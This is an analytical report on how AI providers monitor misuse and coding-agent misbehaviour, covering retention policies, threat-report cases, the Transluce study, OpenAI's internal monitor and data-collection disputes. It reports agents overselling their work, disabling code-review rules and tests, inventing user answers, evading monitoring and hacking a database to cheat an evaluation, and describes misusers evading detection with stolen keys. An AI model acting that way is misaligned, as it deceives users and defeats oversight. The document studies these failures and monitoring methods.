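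The available cases suggest that L varies widely with the kind of misuse. Live screening works well when the request itself is dangerous. In the biology platform case, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the grant application. Another researcher, who was planning work on avian influenza, could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged this help limited and mostly clerical. Blocking a request also prevents the harm, whereas a review of stored sessions may come too late.

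Live screening does much worse when most people who make a request have legitimate reasons for it. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifier allowed it because the research was also useful for weakening such viruses. Retaining the data for longer would not have shown whether this was misuse either, since Anthropic mainly needed to know who the customer was. Anthropic concluded that safe access to this kind of biology requires information about accounts and institutions as well as retained data.

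Retaining data does not guarantee detecting misuse, and the example's 80% may be too optimistic. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions without its safeguards intervening.

### Stolen credentials

Self-selection occurs only if the misuser chose the account's monitoring setting. Thieves often use other people's API keys, which let a program use a provider's models and bill the key's owner. The owner's monitoring setting applies to anyone using the key, so a thief gets zero data retention (ZDR) without applying for it if the owner has it, and cannot refuse monitoring if the owner is monitored.

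Voluntary monitoring looks somewhat better if some misusers use stolen credentials. Suppose that 100 of the 500 misusers use credentials stolen at random from ordinary customers, while the other 400 behave as before. Opt-in monitoring would then catch about 11 misusers instead of 4, and opt-out monitoring would catch 204 instead of 160. However, the classifier might do worse on the stolen accounts because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's.

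According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a single key taken from a victim.

Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Some signs, such as a sudden rise in spending or requests from an unfamiliar country, would appear in account records without anyone reading a prompt. A thief who keeps the volume low and imitates the owner's working hours could avoid both signals, and the provider would then have to compare the thief's requests with the owner's.

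### Moving to models that nobody monitors

People intent on misuse can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the provider can't monitor them. In one case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the reports also described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

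Banning an account may do little to prevent harm once the user has finished building a product. A consultant used Claude to design a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic could stop the design work but not the surveillance. People who misuse AI also divide tasks between commercial providers, so each provider sees only part of what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a growing number of groups that appeared to use several models.

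Still, many of them return to monitored services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two apparently Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy. OpenAI could not say why they chose an American model when Chinese ones were available. The biology platform's operator regained access within days of Anthropic banning the platform's accounts.

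The number of misusers caught is therefore a poor measure of whether monitoring works. If required monitoring drove away 200 of the 500 misusers, the provider would catch 240 instead of 400, but only 60 would still be using its models undetected, compared with 340 under opt-out. Whether the public is safer depends on what the 200 can do with the models they move to. Pushing someone onto a weaker model can be worthwhile, as the case of the avian influenza researcher shows, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve.

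### What the published cases leave out

The threat reports give convincing evidence that misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, but much less evidence of how often investigators would have missed it without retained transcripts.

Anthropic explains how it found each of nine influence operations. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes two more cases to internal detections and the other five to its own investigations. An internal detection could mean a live classifier, an unusual pattern in account records or a search of stored conversations, and each would have different implications for a retention policy. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it found them through automated safeguards and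 investigations, but doesn't say how many came from each.

Evidence from outside the transcripts was sometimes important. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers already known to security companies. The email address used to register one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI relied partly on public posts to connect the networks in the Chinese campaigns of 2026.

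Stored text clearly helps once investigators have a lead. The reports describe people's plans, targets and employers in detail that could hardly have come from billing records. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial is the best sign that stored text also helps find new cases. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. Anthropic could not have run this search if it had discarded everything, but it does not say how much of the search depended on reading conversations.

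The cases are also a skewed sample. Providers can report only the misuse they detect, so their reports can't show how much occurs under zero data retention (ZDR). Many of the published cases involve consumer accounts, and ZDR never applied to those accounts, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, in which a company copied a model's abilities, involved the Fable or Mythos models, the class for which Anthropic began requiring retention in June. Stronger safeguards on those models may be the reason, but the argument for requiring retention is still extrapolated from misuse of other models.

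Providers could improve this evidence without exposing their methods. For each closed case, they could record whether the first lead came from live screening, account records, an outside tip or stored text, then publish the totals. They could also test how many known cases their classifiers would have detected when given only one request at a time.

### Letting only approved customers refuse

As a middle course, a provider can monitor by default and let only customers who pass a check refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat zero data retention (ZDR) this way. OpenAI also requires approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of its abuse logs but lets them use features that store data for other reasons. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* tells applicants that completing the form does not guarantee access to a newer system, which monitors data in storage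 that the customer controls.

In the worked example, suppose that the people who would have opted out of monitoring must now apply to be exempt from it. The provider approves all 49,975 ordinary applicants but rejects some of the 300 misusers. Those it rejects stay on the service and are monitored.

| Misusers rejected | Misusers exempt | Misusers caught | Share of flags that are correct | Misuse among exempt accounts, relative to average |
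|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 160 | 14% | 12 times |
| 50% | 150 | 280 | 23% | 6 times |
| 95% | 15 | 388 | 29% | 0.6 times |

If the provider vets exemption requests well, it catches almost as many misusers as it would under required monitoring, while nearly 50,000 ordinary customers keep their privacy. However, it must reject about 92% of the misusers who apply for an exemption for the exempt group to be no riskier than the average account. Some rejected misusers would probably move to another service, so the provider would catch fewer of them, but those who left would not remain undetected on its own service.

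Thorough vetting would also exclude some ordinary applicants. A freelance programmer whose work is as confidential as a bank's may be unable to supply the contracts, security audits and named contact that a bank can.

Vetting an organisation does not vet the people who use its account. The scientists on the biology platform kept using Claude through partners with ZDR even after Anthropic banned the accounts it found. In the example where vetting rejects 95% of misusers, if one approved company resold access to 100 of them, the number caught would fall from 388 to 308. A thief could do the same with an approved customer's key.

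OpenAI tries to deal with this by making customers who have either exemption responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. That could work well for a hospital that knows its staff and already keeps records, but it is much weaker for a reseller with thousands of anonymous customers, particularly one that earns money from each of them.

OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular customers and models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The company promises written notice in advance, which protects honest customers from an unannounced change in terms and may also prompt them to investigate if one employee or a stolen key is the problem. But the notice also gives a customer who is deliberately misusing the model time to stop or move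 elsewhere before OpenAI retains anything.

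## Detecting misbehaviour by the agent itself

A programmer whose agent lies about test results lacks a fraudster's obvious reason to refuse monitoring. The programmer is usually the one harmed, and may want the provider to see what happened. Refusal should therefore correlate much less with misbehaviour by the agent than with misuse by the user. An opt-in system could still collect many sessions in which an agent misbehaved, even if it caught almost no fraudsters.

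Firms are less willing to share sessions when the work is sensitive, so banks, for example, will often be missing from the data. Users might also prefer not to share sessions in which the agent's misbehaviour helped them but harmed others. For example, a programmer in a hurry may be pleased when an agent skips a slow code review, even though it leaves colleagues with unreviewed code.

### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

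The most direct public measurement is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce that covers about 8,600 real sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

The developers in SWE-chat installed a tool from Entire.io that records agent sessions on a separate branch of the repository and links them to the resulting code. The tool gives developers a searchable history of the prompts behind their code. Because their repositories are public, researchers can also collect the logs. The developers agreed to public logging in general and did not decide for each session whether the agent's behaviour was fit to show.

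Transluce looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. *Overselling* means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the agent's own evidence supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for instance by disabling a test. Transluce counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved these as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In another case, an agent removed the rule requiring code review before merging into the main branch, merged its own work and put the rule back. It told the user only that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging.

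Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written instructions. Transluce had another model draft the instructions, edited them by hand and tried them on 100 random sessions. It read cases marked severe and compared the judge's verdicts with a small human-labelled set. For each severe case, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, and decided whether to uphold the verdict. Transluce reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

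These checks were mainly meant to remove false alarms. The judge also had to rate a case as not severe if the transcript left doubt, so the rates of severe cases probably omit more real cases than they include false ones. The milder verdicts received less scrutiny.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
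| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Transluce's summary gives the rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for all the transcripts, but its charts show them for SWE-chat alone. Across both sources, the rate of severe cases works out at about 1.1% for each behaviour.

Transluce warns against using these results to compare models, because developers used different models for different tasks. The judge found overselling in 62% of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of those with Claude Opus 4.7, but these groups had only 37 and 46 sessions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was used in 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling, so the overall figure mostly describes that model.

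### What the sample can say about other users

If severe monitor evasion had been as common in Transluce's own sessions as in SWE-chat, the judge would have found about 70 cases, but it found at most one. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, though differences in the users, tasks, models or review rules could. A provider that had only one of these collections would get a very different idea of how its agents behave depending on which one it had.

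Even within SWE-chat, the rate depends heavily on a few people. One user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Without this user, the rate would be about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit rules for code review that the agents could break.

A session with no check on the agent's work cannot contain monitor evasion, so the 1.9% rate understates how often agents evade checks when checks exist. Companies that require reviews might see more evasion per session than in SWE-chat, unless they enforce the reviews in a way the agent can't switch off.

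Some of the worst sessions may be missing. *SWE-chat* explains that if a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the log never reaches the repository. Although nobody refused to share these sessions, their absence distorts the results in the same way as consent bias.

Leaving out abandoned sessions could inflate the dataset's average success score, which is 73.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, and at 30% it would fall to 51.2, according to the dataset's creators. They also report that about 16% of the sessions in the September 2026 release come from Entire.io's own repository, where the developers are building the recording tool.

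The study is good evidence that severe misbehaviour occurs in ordinary work, and it gives engineers real examples to examine. It does not measure the rate across all users, which could be higher or lower than the rate in the study.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff

An employer can monitor its staff's agents without asking for volunteers. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. Its monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each full session after it ends, including the agent's commands and internal reasoning. Human reviewers receive the suspicious cases, the more serious ones within 30 minutes.

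According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. It had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and no alerts at the highest severity level.

Agents tried to get around restrictions and monitoring, send files outside the company and manipulate the people using them. OpenAI attributed much of this to the agents being too eager to complete the task. It found no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

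If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts occurred in no more than about one session in 20,000. That is hundreds of times rarer than severe misbehaviour in SWE-chat, but OpenAI and Transluce used different definitions, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose agents behaved better. The rate is more useful for showing what a small sample could miss, since a random sample of 10,000 of those sessions would have had about a 60% chance of containing no such alert.

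Monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, which came mainly from custom or local setups. In a system this large, that could still mean thousands of sessions, and agents in these unusual setups may behave differently from the rest.

The monitor can also miss misbehaviour in sessions it reads. It flagged everything that employees had reported independently, and more, but this is a fairly easy test because employees can report only what they notice. Critics worried that one model might overlook or conceal misbehaviour by another of the same kind. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team agreed that this was a concern and said several monitors, including older models, check each session.

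There had been no top-level alerts by March, but serious incidents were still possible. Later in 2026, according to Transluce, an internal OpenAI agent hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Monitoring everyone at a company removes consent bias among its staff, but their sessions may still differ from customers'. In spring 2026, customers complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. InfoQ (2026) reported that internal tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff had missed all three because the staff's setup differed from the customers'. These were quality faults, but misbehaviour that depends on a customer's setup could escape internal monitoring in the same way.

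### How many sessions it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions and that the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

At the 1.8% rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat, n is 165. At one in 100,000, it is about 300,000.

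The table shows how long a hypothetical provider with a million user sessions a day would take to collect that many sessions.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Sessions needed | Time if users share 1% of sessions | Time if users share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 165 | 24 minutes | Under a minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 7 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | 6 days | 1.6 hours |
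| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 300 days | 3.3 days |

A large provider can therefore find quite rare failures with very low participation if it can wait. Waiting a month may be acceptable for a fault that wastes people's time, but it is far too long for one that destroys their data.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour when a provider finds no cases. If 10,000 shared sessions contain none, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for sessions like the ones it received.

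Volunteers can reveal failures even when they are a poor sample of users, as happened with Go. If users are a fifth less likely to share a session in which the agent misbehaved, the provider needs only about a quarter more sessions to have the same chance of seeing misbehaviour.

The required number of sessions can be much larger when many come from the same people. One person's sessions are often similar, so 300,000 sessions from a few hundred enthusiasts provide less variety than the formula assumes. No number of sessions will reveal a failure that occurs only among users who never share theirs.

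The provider also has to recognise misbehaviour in the sessions it monitors. If it occurs in one session in 100,000, a safety classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

Opt-in monitoring works well for finding failures that occur in many kinds of ordinary work, including rare failures if the provider is large and they are not urgent. It works poorly for failures that occur only in confidential projects or unattended pipelines, and for rare failures that need a quick response.

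Opt-in monitoring also gives less help to individual victims. If a fault damages the work of 1,000 users and a tenth of them share their sessions, the provider can use the transcripts to identify and warn only about 100 of them. It can still fix the fault for everyone, but the other 900 may not learn that they were affected.

### Reporting only aggregates

A provider can also have a model read sessions and show its analysts only the patterns across large groups. This makes it possible to include people who have not agreed to let anyone read their transcripts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this with conversations:

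1. *Extract.* A Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software computes simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
2. *Group.* Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts similar answers together.
3. *Drop small groups.* Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or accounts.
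4. *Describe.* A model looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. *Audit.* A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. *Arrange.* Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

The system is meant to protect small organisations as well as individuals. A description that identified a 15-person business would count as a privacy failure even if it named no individual.

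To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, scored how much private information remained after each stage, and found none in the final groups.

The privacy result is encouraging but not a guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues rely on several imperfect layers of protection because, they explain, mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to a system that writes free text. An ordinary set of conversations also may not show what a determined attacker could do. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from this kind of output.

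Clio's protections make it poor at finding rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A behaviour that occurs in one session in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million sessions, so Clio would drop the group even if it contained every case. If Clio grouped sessions by task, it would probably scatter the cases across groups, because an agent can lie about its work on almost any task. Asking the model about the agent's conduct instead would help bring the cases together, but the group would still be too small.

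An engineer could see a large group of sessions called "agent claimed to run tests that it had not run" and still not know which session to examine, what caused the failure or whom to warn. It would also be hard to check the model's labels without reading some of the sessions.

Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool for safety. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final audit and can link results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and they may then read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. Anthropic can trace an incident this way only because the output is no longer purely aggregate. It excludes some accounts from these runs, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

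Anthropic applied Clio to an early kind of agent in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a desktop computer. It ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions to look for risks that its tests had not anticipated, then used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts.

In 2026 several of Clio's creators published a study of how people use Claude Code. *SWE-chat* compared its results with theirs and found broad agreement on how long Claude Code works before returning to the user. But in the SWE-chat data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. The difference may come from the users or from how the researchers counted. Outsiders can check SWE-chat's count against the transcripts, but they cannot check a company's aggregates this way.

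Anthropic has given outside partners some access through "Anthropic Insights" runs, which also sort data into clusters. Anthropic reviewed the results before sharing them and removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it also lets the company decide what the partners can see.

### What users notice and report

User reports don't depend on whether monitoring is opt-in or opt-out, and they work well when the damage is obvious, because the people affected have good reason to complain. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said this usually happened when people ran Codex with full access and without its protections. The model would try to set up a temporary directory and delete the user's home directory by mistake.

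Developers are less likely to notice a false statement by an agent than some other kinds of misbehaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counted only problems to which developers objected during the session, and found 16,118. In about 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. Often it said that something was finished, but the developer tried it and found that it did not work. The study would not have counted these cases if the developer had not tried the work.

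Developers' objections reveal some kinds of misbehaviour more reliably than others. Developers tend to object when an agent ignores a direct instruction, but they may quietly fix a small coding error. Among the minority of problems that the agent or developer visibly resolved, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%. This kind of detection depends on someone watching, so it will miss much of what unattended agents do.

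Security flaws are another example. *SWE-chat* used an automated scanner to look for possible vulnerabilities in new code. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, it contained about 3.8 times as many per line as code written by people alone. Yet developers objected to the agent's work at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so their complaints would have given a provider little indication of the difference.

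A report can also be the only way for engineers to see what happened. Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's September 2025 explanation of why it had struggled to investigate complaints that Claude had become less reliable. The company said its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

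Claude Code's request to share a transcript can reach users who think the session went well and so wouldn't complain. Their transcripts might contain false claims that they believed, but the provider would find these only by checking transcripts that nobody had complained about. Anthropic says it asks for transcripts to improve Claude Code, which need not involve looking for misbehaviour. If it studied only sessions with poor ratings, it would probably find little more misbehaviour than it would by waiting for complaints.

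According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not show the request to share transcripts to organisations that have zero data retention (ZDR) or have disabled product feedback. Turning off telemetry also disables the survey, so a developer who only wanted to stop sending usage metrics is never asked to share transcripts. Anthropic therefore cannot use either telemetry or shared transcripts to learn about the people missing from the other.

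## Coding agents whose settings did not control what was collected

Whether a setting is on or off by default matters only if it controls the collection users have in mind. In July 2026, users of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), learned that it had been uploading their entire repositories. Turning off "Improve the model", the privacy setting most of them would have tried first, did not stop the uploads.

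### What Grok Build uploaded

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) tested version 0.2.93 of the tool by routing its traffic through a program that decrypts and records each request before passing it on. Each test file contained a unique marker, so any marker in the recorded traffic would identify its source file.

Grok Build's traffic used two channels. One carried the conversation with the model, including the contents of any file the agent opened. When the agent opened a file of fake passwords, it sent them to the server unmasked. The other channel led to a Google Cloud storage area named `grok-code-session-traces`.

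In one test, cereblab asked the agent to reply "OK" and not to read any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository as a Git bundle, a single file that holds a project's tracked files and their history. The captured bundle contained the marker from a file the agent had never opened, and a test with a second repository gave the same result. Because the bundle included the history, it could expose a password that a developer had committed and later deleted.

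Another test used 12 GB of random files that the model never read. The storage channel carried 5.1 GiB before cereblab stopped recording, about 27,800 times the 192 KB that the model channel carried. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* described the 192 KB as what the task required. The ratio mostly reflects the size of the test repository. The "OK" test is better evidence of unnecessary collection because that task needed no files.

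The "Improve the model" switch was off during the "OK" test, but SpaceXAI's server still sent the program settings that enabled uploads, because the switch controlled only whether the company could train on the data.

Other users found signs of the same behaviour. One, posting as wetlink, found 339 queued snapshots of code in local logs, including some from a session run in a home directory. Two users told The Stack that their logs appeared to show uploads of private repositories (*Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*).

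The captures show that the code reached SpaceXAI's storage, but cereblab did not claim that the company trained on it or that staff read it. The tests did not cover files that a developer had told Git to ignore. According to The Hacker News, cereblab also found that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

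### What SpaceXAI said and changed

The uploads stopped on July 13 without a software update, because SpaceXAI had changed the settings on its server. When cereblab ran the same version six more times, it recorded no uploads. The Hacker News reported that a later version still contained the upload code, so the company could have turned uploads back on by changing the settings again.

SpaceXAI said that it never retained code or session traces from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). It told consumers they could run the `/privacy` command to stop retention and delete data already collected. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

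Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a fuller statement from the company. In it, the company acknowledged that retention had been on by default in the early beta for users without zero data retention (ZDR), but maintained that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." The company said it had turned off default retention for everyone from July 12. It also published the program's source code.

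This account and cereblab's results can both be true. Grok Build had other switches, including `disable_codebase_upload` in a local configuration file. In wetlink's test, that switch blocked repository uploads even when other settings forced them on. SpaceXAI would have respected the choice of a user who set it, but turning off "Improve the model" alone did not disable uploads in the sense the company apparently meant.

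Most people could hardly have used this opt-out. cereblab found no mention of the repository upload in the installation script or introductory instructions, so users would first have had to learn that the upload existed. In cereblab's test, the `/privacy` command changed what SpaceXAI promised to retain but did not reduce what the program sent.

Axios reported that it was unclear how many people the uploads had affected, how long SpaceXAI had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could verify that it was gone. SpaceXAI had not explained why it uploaded whole repositories by default. Deleting all the data would not make an exposed password safe again, so The Hacker News advised users to replace any password that the agent had read or that appeared in a project's history.

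### A hidden marker in Claude Code

A smaller case of data collection caused a separate dispute because Anthropic had disguised it. Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that includes the date. On June 30, 2026, the developer Thereallo (2026) reported that the program could make barely visible changes to the sentence giving the date. The changes indicated whether the computer used a Chinese time zone and what kind of gateway, or intermediate server, was handling its requests.

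According to Agentpedia, the program checked the gateway's address against about 147 domains, including those of Chinese companies and resellers, and 11 keywords associated with AI labs. It added no marker for the large majority of users, who connect directly to Anthropic. When the marker was active, turning off telemetry would apparently have made no difference, because the marker was sent in the prompt itself.

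Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer described the marker as "an experiment we launched in March" meant to detect unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). Placing the signal in the prompt suits this purpose because a reseller can hide its customers' account details but normally has to pass on what they send to the model. Anthropic removed the marker after Thereallo's report but had published no detailed explanation by July 7.

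*Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026) reports that soon after the discovery, China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and Alibaba banned the program from July 10. Anthropic replied that it had never offered its services in China and had used the code only to stop unauthorised use. The researchers had found a hidden signal that did not give anyone access to users' computers, so "backdoor" overstates the finding. Alibaba was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had accused it in June of trying to clone Claude.

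Thereallo thought it made sense for Anthropic to look for resellers and did not consider the feature malicious, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Thereallo objected to hiding the signal in ordinary English in a tool for developers. People who give an agent access to private files have good reason to inspect what it sends. Once they know that an ordinary-looking sentence has carried a hidden signal, they have less reason to trust the rest of the log, even though Anthropic was looking for abuse.

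In Anthropic's defence, people can avoid a check more easily if they know about it. This is a good reason to keep the exact signals secret, but a weaker reason to hide that any check exists. Anthropic could have disclosed that Claude Code looks for signs of unauthorised resale and may report a user's approximate location, without publishing the list of domains or explaining how it sent the result.

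Such a notice would have prompted some resellers to search for the check, but they already had the code on their computers and more reason than most users to examine it. Thereallo found the check within about four months of its launch. Those months may still have been useful to Anthropic, which does not appear to have published the experiment's results. A provider can keep a check secret for longer by analysing account activity on its own servers, without placing concealed code on customers' machines.

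### Losing a longer cache by refusing telemetry

In April 2026, users complained that turning off Claude Code's telemetry also shortened the life of its prompt cache, which saves the server from reprocessing a session's history each time the agent resends it. The cache lasted an hour with telemetry on but only five minutes with it off, so a developer who opted out and took a short break might have to pay for the whole session to be processed again.

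Gamma Interface reports that a developer posting as EmpireJones tested whether disabling telemetry changed how Claude Code cached tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). In the normal configuration, Claude Code put 8,215 tokens in the one-hour cache and none in the five-minute cache. With telemetry disabled, it put 8,094 in the five-minute cache and none in the one-hour cache. A broader setting that blocks nonessential traffic had the same effect. Other users reproduced the result on Windows and macOS.

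An Anthropic engineer posting as bcherny explained that the company was testing the longer cache through experiment gates, settings that the program fetches from a server. Disabling telemetry also stopped Claude Code from fetching them, so it used the built-in value of five minutes. EmpireJones's test shows the effect but not whether it was a deliberate penalty or a side effect. The engineer's explanation is supported by Anthropic's response. According to Gamma Interface, the company released a fix the same day, which made one hour the built-in value for the kinds of session where it usually helped.

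The financial cost was probably modest. A one-hour cache costs more to create than a five-minute one and saves money only if the user returns to the session often enough after a pause. Anthropic kept the five-minute cache for subagents because users seldom resume them. *Claude Code Prompt Caching* also describes the expected savings as small, and far less than the twelvefold difference in cache duration.

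However, even a small penalty for turning telemetry off makes participation harder to interpret. Some people may leave it on because they want the longer cache, and a provider that counts them as willing to share data would overestimate agreement. People who run long sessions with frequent pauses lose the most, so the penalty could also change which kinds of work appear in the data.

Anthropic later added a variable that, according to its release notes, stops the program from fetching experimental settings while leaving telemetry on. Previously, users could refuse the two only together. But the people who complained in April wanted to turn telemetry off and keep the benefits of the experiments.

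### Planted prompts and broken retention promises

A user can inspect what a program sends, but it is much harder to find out what happens to the data afterwards. To investigate this, researchers at the security company Dragos put traceable secrets in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they found breaches at three AI providers, thefts of prompts, and systems that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

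The test ran from July to November 2026. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody else had a reason to know them, so if someone later visited the address or tried the keys, the researchers could identify the prompt that had exposed them.

Many of the requests passed through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives developers one interface to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model. A request could pass through several companies, each able to read all of it, but a privacy flag bound only the first company. One router secretly forwarded requests to a marketplace where the cheapest seller handled them.

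The researchers found three different problems:

- *Theft.* None of the three breached providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest to mid-July. At two of the providers, the stolen requests included some marked for ZDR.
- *Reading by resellers.* Sellers in one marketplace could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. Some appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to test servers mentioned in the prompts.
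- *Extraction by a model maker.* Systems at one Chinese AI lab extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did the same for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for ZDR or no data collection.

These figures come from *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the account, which also reports a November 24 statement by the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for ZDR, and automatically visited some of those addresses. The company found no other disclosure of prompts or responses in the requests it checked. It turned the system off on the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses from its logs.

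MiniMax's explanation shows how a company can keep part of a prompt without treating it as ordinary prompt storage. A security team may consider an address in a log harmless, but the address can contain a secret or lead to a private document.

The thefts are different because an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it, even if the provider never meant to store it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a privacy flag does not protect prompts from an attacker who is already inside. A stolen ZDR prompt therefore does not prove that the provider broke its retention promise. Systematic extraction and logging of addresses is much better evidence of that.

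In response to the findings in its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter removed three providers, notified potentially affected customers and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (the entry points that providers offer for particular models). Some of those withdrawals were precautionary, so not all 125 endpoints had proven violations. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

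OpenRouter's response and MiniMax's admission make the central findings hard to dismiss as marketing, even though Dragos and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, both sell security products. Those findings don't show how often major providers fail to keep their promises to customers who deal with them directly. Dragos considered direct use the least exposed arrangement, though its tests also recorded some large American providers fetching a planted address again after the request.

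### Ways to check a setting

The settings in these cases covered less than a user might have assumed, and in one case more:

| Setting | What it controlled | What it left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build: "Improve the model" | Training on the user's data | Upload of the repository |
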